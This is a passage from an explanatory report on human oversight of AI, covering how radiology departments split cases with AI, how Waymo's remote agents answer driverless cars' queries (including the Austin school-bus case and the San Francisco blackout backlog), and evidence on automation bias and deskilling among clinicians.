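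A record like this is useful only if the correct answers arrive quickly, which they often don't in breast screening. The method seems better suited to work in which a laboratory result shows within hours whether the expert was right.

### Marking the AI's territory in advance

People can decide beforehand where the AI may act, instead of estimating its reliability case by case. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. In their keyword experiment, participants chose the words after looking at how the AI judged comments containing them. Combining the keywords with the AI worked best on Wikipedia comments, but on Reddit the keywords did better without the AI.

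The choice of keywords helps explain the difference. On Reddit, some insults were so reliably abusive that reporting every comment containing them worked well, and the AI added little. On Wikipedia, the AI could handle even a word as common as "you", because it was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary remarks, which no participant could have done with a simple rule.

The AI's help could also mislead people. Participants who saw a list of the words the AI relied on most wrote rules faster, but on Reddit their rules as a set were less precise than those of participants who worked without the AI. Many chose from the list a swear word that often appears in harmless Reddit comments. Participants had no figures for the AI's accuracy and had to judge it from examples, much as a hospital might with newly bought software.

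A hospital could apply the same idea by letting an AI read only adults' X-rays from one type of scanner. A child's X-ray would then go to a radiologist however confident the AI was, which avoids the main weakness of a confidence threshold. A car's operational design domain is a similar boundary. Waymo's closed-lane failures show the limitation of such a boundary. Freeways were inside the domain, and the company learned only from incidents that its cars could not handle some situations there.

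### Dividing cases between the AI and the radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research want radiology departments to organise much more of their work in this way. In an editorial in *Radiology*, which its publisher summarises in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), they argue that radiologists who share each case with an AI don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, they expect separate roles to reduce both automation bias and "automation neglect", in which people dismiss correct AI findings.

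They describe three ways to separate the roles:

- The AI goes first, for instance by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The department allocates cases, so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the rest get both.

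AI and radiologists might divide the work in three ways: the AI might rule out normal scans, its risk score might determine how many people read a scan (as in the MASAI trial), or complex cases might go to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* reports that the informatics leaders prefer the third.

CoDoC's results provide some evidence for allocation, as does a Norwegian study of 30,724 breast examinations described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026). If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. These figures, like those from the CoDoC tests, were calculated from past records.

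One objection is that dividing the cases gives up the benefit of a second look. In the Northwell study, the AI and the radiologists each found aneurysms that the other missed, 85 in total. If each scan had gone to only one of them, the hospital would have had to choose the right reader every time to find all 85. Dividing the cases works best for scans on which the second reader finds almost nothing, such as the mammograms that the PRAIM software tagged as normal. It needs a reliable way to recognise those scans, so it depends on the same imperfect routing methods.

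Radiologists may also get better at sharing cases with an AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while diagnostic speed and patient mortality held steady.

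That is hard to reconcile with the claim that radiologists are stuck between distrust and dependence. But the radiologists may have brought the figure down from 30% to 12% either by learning which alerts to believe or by checking them less carefully. Unchanged mortality doesn't show which explanation is right, since a modest rise in missed clots or unnecessary treatment might not noticeably affect it.

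Others object to letting an AI handle any patients alone. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology researcher at Northwestern University, argues that medicine needs AI teammates instead of AI doctors. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves want pilot programmes in real clinics first, RSNA reports, with openly published results for accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. Such trials would fill a large gap, because most studies still test the algorithm by itself, according to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). The most useful design would randomly assign scans to shared or divided reading, which none of the studies above did.

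## How do remote staff help a driverless car, and how well does it work?

Driverless-car companies already hand difficult cases on public roads to remote staff, whereas researchers have tested many deferral methods only on past records. The staff sit in offices, sometimes on another continent, and see the street through the car's cameras. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator and critic of the industry, asked seven companies how this works, and most of the public detail comes from their replies. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

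### One request, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The request goes through these steps:

1. The software cannot tell which lane the cones close, so it sends a question. The car may slow down or stop, and the software keeps reassessing the scene while it waits.
2. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free member of staff, or agent, who has passed the test for that type of request.
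3. The agent watches live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent says which lane is closed. In harder cases, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The software compares the answer with what the sensors now show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car puts off taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

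Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's reply to Markey, and the software resolves most questions before they respond. The agents do not watch the cars between requests, so they can help only if the software detects that something is unclear. If it wrongly classifies a lane as open, as may have happened in some of the freeway incidents, it does not send the agents a question.

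At Motional, another driverless-taxi company, the remote agent approves the car's proposed plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional credits in its reply to better software. The smaller share doesn't prove that the number of such sessions fell, but it suggests that software can take over some of the work remote staff do today.

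### Driving the car from a distance

In remote driving, a staff member controls the car's movement instead of giving it advice. Tesla says in its reply that its staff may do this as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool that would let specially trained staff move a stopped car from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. The companies therefore describe advice and driving as slightly more separate than they are.

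The distinction matters because of latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. A remote driver would see a pedestrian late, and the command to brake would also take time to reach the car. An agent who tells the car which lane is closed doesn't have to react that fast, because the software still does the braking.

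### When no answer comes

All seven companies say their cars can drive safely without remote help. If the connection fails or nobody answers, the car should stop safely by itself, as SAE Level 4 requires. Aurora's lorries would pull off the freeway, for example, and Waymo's cars would keep driving until they found a suitable place to pull over. If remote staff can't solve a problem, the company may send somebody to collect the car.

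Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without guidance. A stop that is safe for the passengers can still cause trouble for everyone else, particularly in a traffic lane.

### The school bus in Austin

In the Austin case described earlier, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent answered "No" to its query about whether the bus had active signals. Human drivers committed five of the six violations at that stop, according to the NTSB. Three of those drivers passed the bus after the Waymo car had stopped, a fourth passed before the agent answered, and a fifth followed the Waymo car.

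The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence. The agent's answer was wrong, but the video may have been unclear, for instance, or seeing other cars drive past may have misled the agent. Latency is unlikely to explain the error, since a delay of a fraction of a second matters only if the scene changes during it, and several cars had passed the bus while the Waymo car stood there.

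The case also shows a weakness in the companies' main safeguard. All seven told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice. The software can check a proposed path for cyclists and other obstacles, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it could not settle itself.

It could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the bus has its signals on, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

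(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

These figures are invented, but they show that it can make sense for a car to stay put even when a reliable agent tells it to go, because waiting delays the trip by a few seconds and a mistake could kill a child. A second agent's opinion would also help, provided the two agents didn't misread the same video in the same way.

### Violations before and after the recall

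The Austin incident came after Waymo had recalled its cars for passing school buses. The first known case was in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus near children who were getting off.

In its recall filing to NHTSA, Waymo gave a software fault as the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes concluded that the car was blocking the bus and should move. As in some of the freeway failures, the software recognised the object but prioritised the wrong goal.

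| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the faulty software across much of its fleet |
| 22 September | A car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars that already have the fix |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses in Austin |
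| 9 November | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

The Austin school district found its own cases by reviewing video from its bus cameras. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Cities without such cameras may therefore have missed similar violations.

By early December the district had counted 19 violations. School Bus Fleet quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, which Waymo finished installing on 17 November, but that delay can't explain the violations in January. The district let Waymo's engineers test their cars with its buses in a car park in December, and Waymo updated the software again, but School Transportation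 News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports that the violations continued.

Most of the incidents NHTSA is now examining happened after the November 2025 fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations depend on someone noticing the violation.

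It is also unclear how often remote staff contributed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo when each car had requested help and demanded video of any remote assistance. The answers could show whether the wrong "No" in January was an isolated mistake and how often agents correctly told a car to stay where it was.

### Are the cars worse than human drivers around school buses?

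In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars met thousands of school buses a week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that the cars' safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

Philip Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the opposite. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he estimates that Waymo's record on these violations is "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers, though he calls the analysis back-of-the-envelope. He also points out that the Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while its school buses were running, and Waymo refused. He adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars but apparently didn't.

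According to School Transportation News, one in four Waymo vehicles illegally passed a school bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, a ratio of about 65. This ratio exaggerates the difference in driving, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. If each Waymo car met ten times as many stopped buses as an ordinary car, the ratio would fall to 6.5.

A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of stopped buses that each group of drivers encountered. The thousands of human violations reported in Austin don't show which group does better, since there are far more human drivers. Peña gave no violation rate for either group, although Waymo's safety board had reviewed figures on human drivers before it decided on the recall. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped buses each car has encountered, which would allow a rate to be calculated for Waymo's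 cars but not for human drivers.

Until such figures are public, Koopman's estimate is too rough to show how large the difference is. But Peña's claim is less well supported, because an absence of collisions does not show that the cars obey the law more often, and the violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed them.

### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

Markey's main complaint is that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. His office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The report is written from a critic's point of view, but anyone can check this finding against the letters.

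The companies gave several reasons for refusing to share the figures. Waymo said they would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also said that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software because the car resolves most of them alone, and that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently.

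These are reasonable objections to ranking companies by their number of requests, but weaker reasons for publishing nothing, because companies could report how often an answer changed what the car did and how often it was wrong. Waymo already grades its agents on correctness and speed, and immediately withdraws the certification of those who make mistakes. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, has checked Waymo's training and procedures, but Waymo's account of the audit does not include an error rate. Even a very low error rate could matter in a large fleet. If agents answered 10,000 questions a day and got 99.9% right, they would give ten wrong answers.

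The criticism of latency seems less important. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office considers the overseas arrangement risky and notes that the delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo replies that its agents don't help with collision avoidance and that both delays are about as short as the blink of an eye. An extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference when an answer takes seconds.

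Markey's office also objects that the agents in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo says it trains them in American road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The agent who answered "No" in the Austin case was in Michigan, so that case is not evidence against the overseas staff.

### One power cut, many questions

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

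SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a harsher account, based on a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

On an ordinary day, questions from different cars are mostly unrelated, so a modest number of staff can serve a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each car sent one question an hour and each question occupied an agent for 30 seconds, an average of 25 agents would be busy. Both of those numbers are invented, because Waymo publishes neither. If the questions arrived independently, the number of busy agents would usually stay within about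 10 of the average, so the company would almost never need all 70.

A power cut removes that independence, because one event makes many cars send questions at once. If R questions arrive per hour and the agents can answer only C, a car that asks after t hours has to wait about

t · (R − C) / C hours

If each question takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 8,400 an hour. The table assumes that a third of the fleet is in the blackout and that each of those cars sends ten questions an hour, while each of the others still sends one.

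| Situation | Agents | Questions per hour | Answers possible per hour | Wait after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cars, ordinary day | 70 | 3,000 | 8,400 | Almost none |
| 3,000 cars, blackout | 70 | 12,000 | 8,400 | 26 minutes |
| 3,000 cars, blackout | 140 | 12,000 | 16,800 | Almost none |
| 6,000 cars, blackout | 70 | 24,000 | 8,400 | 111 minutes |
| 6,000 cars, blackout | 140 | 24,000 | 16,800 | 26 minutes |

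Doubling the fleet without hiring more agents makes the wait more than four times as long. Real waits would probably be shorter than these, because a car stuck waiting doesn't reach the next dark junction and request help again. Even so, a company that staffs for ordinary days will have too few agents when a whole district loses power.

Having cars send fewer questions can work as well as hiring more remote staff. If the cars in the blackout sent five questions an hour instead of ten, the 70 agents could keep up with all 7,000 questions. Waymo took this approach after the power cut, giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Waymo told the hearing that it had also begun to prioritise urgent problems, but would not give its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have enough capacity to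 respond faster.

If agents nearly always confirmed that a car could cross, Waymo lost little by removing some of those checks. It had introduced them as a precaution in its early days, and its software can often proceed safely without an answer. But information about power cuts won't help with other problems. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could block roads with debris and damage the phone network, so the cars would need remote help more often and have more trouble requesting it.

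## Why do human supervisors miss an AI's errors?

When a driverless car is unsure, it sends a question to a remote agent, who can still answer wrongly, as happened with the school bus in Austin. Most supervisors, such as radiologists reading alongside an AI or drivers whose cars steer themselves, get no such prompt and have to notice an error in output that looks the same as usual.

Human oversight can fail because supervisors accept bad advice from the AI, combine good advice badly with their own judgement, let their attention drift, or are out of practice at the task. The evidence is strongest for the first two causes and weakest for the last.

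### Accepting wrong advice

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both automation bias and complacency (a general tendency to rely on the machine) to how people divide their attention. People spend less effort checking answers that are usually correct, which is often sensible but means they can miss the wrong ones.

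Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how exposed radiologists are in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

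| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was simulated and erred far more often than any hospital would accept, so these error rates don't carry over to a real clinic.

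A smaller study from 2026 used real mistakes made by a commercial AI. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten people read mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

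Eye-tracking showed that on those cancers, readers with AI made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the loss of 32 percentage points, so the readers probably looked at the images almost as thoroughly as before but were less willing to recall a woman for a spot the software hadn't marked.

False alarms did less damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The software scored each mark from 0 to 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried. Chen's team therefore advises manufacturers to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

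Less experienced readers may not dismiss false marks so easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times.

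All of these experiments contained an unusually high share of AI errors. A lung pathology trial gives a better idea of how the AI's help compares with its harm when errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 readings, automation bias led a pathologist to adopt the AI's error and make a wrong diagnosis. In 477, about 40 times as many, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI was right with it.

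Doctors also rely on language models when they shouldn't, as Chanda and colleagues found. Fluent explanations may make this worse. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A radiologist who doesn't accept the AI's answer outright still has to decide how much weight to give it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023. The radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The researchers judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced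 chest specialists, because most of the conditions being diagnosed have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did use the predictions, since their estimates moved towards them. Seeing a prediction made them more accurate when its confidence was very high and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain but made confident ones less accurate.

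Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two predictions as independent evidence although both were based partly on the same X-ray.

A simplified example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose a disease is as likely as not before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist then puts the probability at 70% and so does the AI. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply:

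(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) ≈ 5.4, or a probability of 84%

But if the radiologist and the AI are both reacting to the same faint shadow, the AI adds no information and the correct estimate is still 70%. A radiologist who treats the AI's reading as independent evidence, but gives it only half its proper weight, counts the shadow one and a half times and reaches 78%. If doctors order a biopsy above 75%, this patient gets one because of that error.

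Giving the AI too little weight does less harm by itself than double counting. Suppose the AI has found something the radiologist overlooked, and its probability estimate is 95% while the radiologist's is 40%. Proper weighting gives 93%. Half weight gives 74%, which is too low but much closer than 40%. In the researchers' theory, underweighting alone still leaves the radiologist better off with the AI, whereas double counting can leave them worse off.

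These radiologists trusted the AI too little, while those in the mammography experiments trusted it too much. The findings are compatible, because the mammography results come from cases in which the AI was wrong, whereas Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight that radiologists gave to good and bad predictions alike. Someone who moves part of the way towards every prediction will move too little when it is right and too far when it is wrong. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, doesn't help with the underlying difficulty, which is telling right predictions from wrong ones.

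Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how best to allocate the cases. They found that most should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both together. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the four researchers, made the proposal for separate roles discussed earlier, and this experiment is probably the best evidence for it. The calculation also shows that joint reading would be best for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The experiment did not establish whether they can be trained to do so.

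### Watching a system that seldom fails

A radiologist examines every scan, but someone who continuously supervises a machine may have nothing to do for hours. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed this problem in industrial plants, where designers automated the routine work and left the operator to handle abnormal conditions that the system could not. Bainbridge argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Yet the operator spends most of the time monitoring and gets little practice at running the plant.

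The best-documented example from driving is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes.

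Bus & Motorcoach News reports that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software tracked her without classifying her as a risk. The operator was looking down towards her phone. According to The Verge (2019), she was reportedly streaming a television show, against Uber's rules, and investigators found that she had been glancing away from the road more than a third of the time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, when it was about 35 centimetres away.

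An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. The distance a car needs is

v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before the driver brakes, and a is the rate at which it slows down. The table assumes 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road. The delays are examples, chosen to show what each extra second costs.

| Time before braking | Distance covered at 65 mph before braking | Total stopping distance at 39 mph | Total stopping distance at 65 mph |
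|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 39 m | 89 m |
| 2 seconds | 58 m | 57 m | 118 m |
| 4 seconds | 116 m | 91 m | 177 m |
| 6 seconds | 174 m | 126 m | 235 m |

At a steady 39 mph, the car would have covered about 98 metres in the 5.6 seconds. The operator could therefore have taken about four seconds to react and still stopped in time, though in the dark she might not have seen the woman as early as the sensors detected her. At 65 mph, the same warning would leave about three and a half seconds to react. In that time, a driver who is looking at a phone must look up, work out what is happening and realise that the car isn't going to respond. Only supervisors need that last step, because someone who is driving the car already knows whether it is about to brake.

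The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, which Uber's rule against phones had evidently not been enough to prevent. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency.

Supervision of these cars did sometimes work. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and that on one occasion a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision. One fatal crash is also not enough evidence to determine how often supervisors look away.

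Still, the operator in Tempe had essentially the same task as the driver of any Level 2 car, which is to watch throughout and respond at once. Those drivers have no employer checking on them, and they bought the system partly so that driving would demand less of them, so they probably won't be more vigilant than someone paid to watch.

### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Bainbridge's argument also implies that people who hand a task to a machine will lose the skill they need to take it back. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a 2026 survey of American health workers were worried about losing skills in this way. The study that raised the most concern comes from Poland.

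Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how often doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

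Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* wrongly describes the fall as worst among less experienced doctors, but all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

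There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill:

- Their workload changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the doctors may have been hurried or may have seen different kinds of patient.
- Detection with the AI switched on was only 25.3%, which is also below the original 28.4%. A loss of unaided skill does not easily explain why doctors with AI did no better than they had without it. Busier clinics or different patients would explain both figures.
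- The centres that had the highest detection rates beforehand fell the most, which is what one would expect if part of their earlier lead had been luck.
- The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They interpret the low figure with AI differently, as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. They also dismiss the possibility that detection was simply drifting over time, because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. But by that reasoning, it is equally unlikely that AI eroded those skills that quickly.

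A drop in effort is more plausible than a loss of ability, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused. In a published reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov suspect that doctors start waiting for the software's marks instead of searching for growths. A doctor with that habit might find fewer growths on a day when no marks appear.

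Two other studies did not find a decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

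| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish ones. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller decline of up to about five percentage points.

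The second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), ran for three years at one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Okumura and colleagues compared 4,712 matched patients and found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas even seemed to improve. The team included developers of the software, which is a reason for some caution.

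Together, these results suggest that colonoscopy software is unlikely to make doctors lose skill quickly. They are much weaker evidence about doctors who have worked with AI for a decade or trained with it from the start. Budzyń and colleagues now describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses.

### Which remedies have been tested?

Warning people about the particular cases where the AI is likely to be wrong is the remedy with the clearest measured benefit. In the experiment described earlier, such warnings reduced people's errors by about a third, but the task was adjusting numerical predictions, not reading scans. General warnings seem much weaker. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

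If doctors record their judgement before they see the AI's answer, it can't influence their first look. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), some doctors got the AI's opinion first and others got it second. *AI Consilium* reports that both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but that doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In one part of the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists always read the X-ray without AI before reading it with AI, and the researchers found no sign that this order affected diagnostic quality.

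Recording an answer before seeing the AI's may also replace one mistake with another, since clinicians often stick to a wrong answer they have recorded, as described earlier. They also don't always re-examine the case after seeing the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's. When they changed only their confidence and not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Still, a recorded first answer lets a hospital measure whether its doctors' overrides help, which may be the best reason to ask for one.

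Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each AI output, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. He proposed these measures after his experiment, which did not test them. Showing probabilities is unlikely to be enough, because the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw them and still misused them.

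The re-analysis of 74 papers described earlier suggests that people make better use of AI when they get feedback on the right answers, but its estimate is too uncertain to confirm this. In the Kenyan clinics, staff ignored fewer of the AI's warnings after coaching and comparison with their colleagues. That taught them to act on good advice, which is a different skill from catching bad advice.

A hospital could provide that second kind of practice by planting known errors among routine cases and telling the reader afterwards. The mammography experiments show that planted errors can reveal who follows the AI too readily, but they did not test whether the readers improved.

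**Monitoring attention.** A camera in Uber's car recorded the operator looking away. The recording helped investigators, but a camera can prevent a crash only if a person or software responds while the operator is still looking away. The safety board recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing on public roads, AZPM reports. The recommendation is based on a crash investigation, which can identify a missing safeguard but can't measure how well it would have worked.

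**Practice without AI.** Airline pilots get special training to keep up their skills despite autopilot. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) want something similar for doctors. They propose regular periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

The colonoscopy studies give only limited evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves doctors' skills, because neither compared doctors who had such practice with doctors who didn't. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, so if their decline was real, frequent work without AI did not prevent it. The doctors in the three-year study also worked both with and without AI, and their detection held up. Separate records of work without AI still seem worthwhile, since a hospital would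 otherwise not notice a decline.

### When the AI gets better

As an AI improves, its supervisor can become less useful in two ways. There are fewer errors to catch, and the supervisor may catch a smaller share of them after learning from experience that checking rarely finds one. This may be one reason the radiologists described earlier came to reject fewer of the AI's findings of blood clots.

The table uses invented figures to show how the two effects combine over 10,000 cases.

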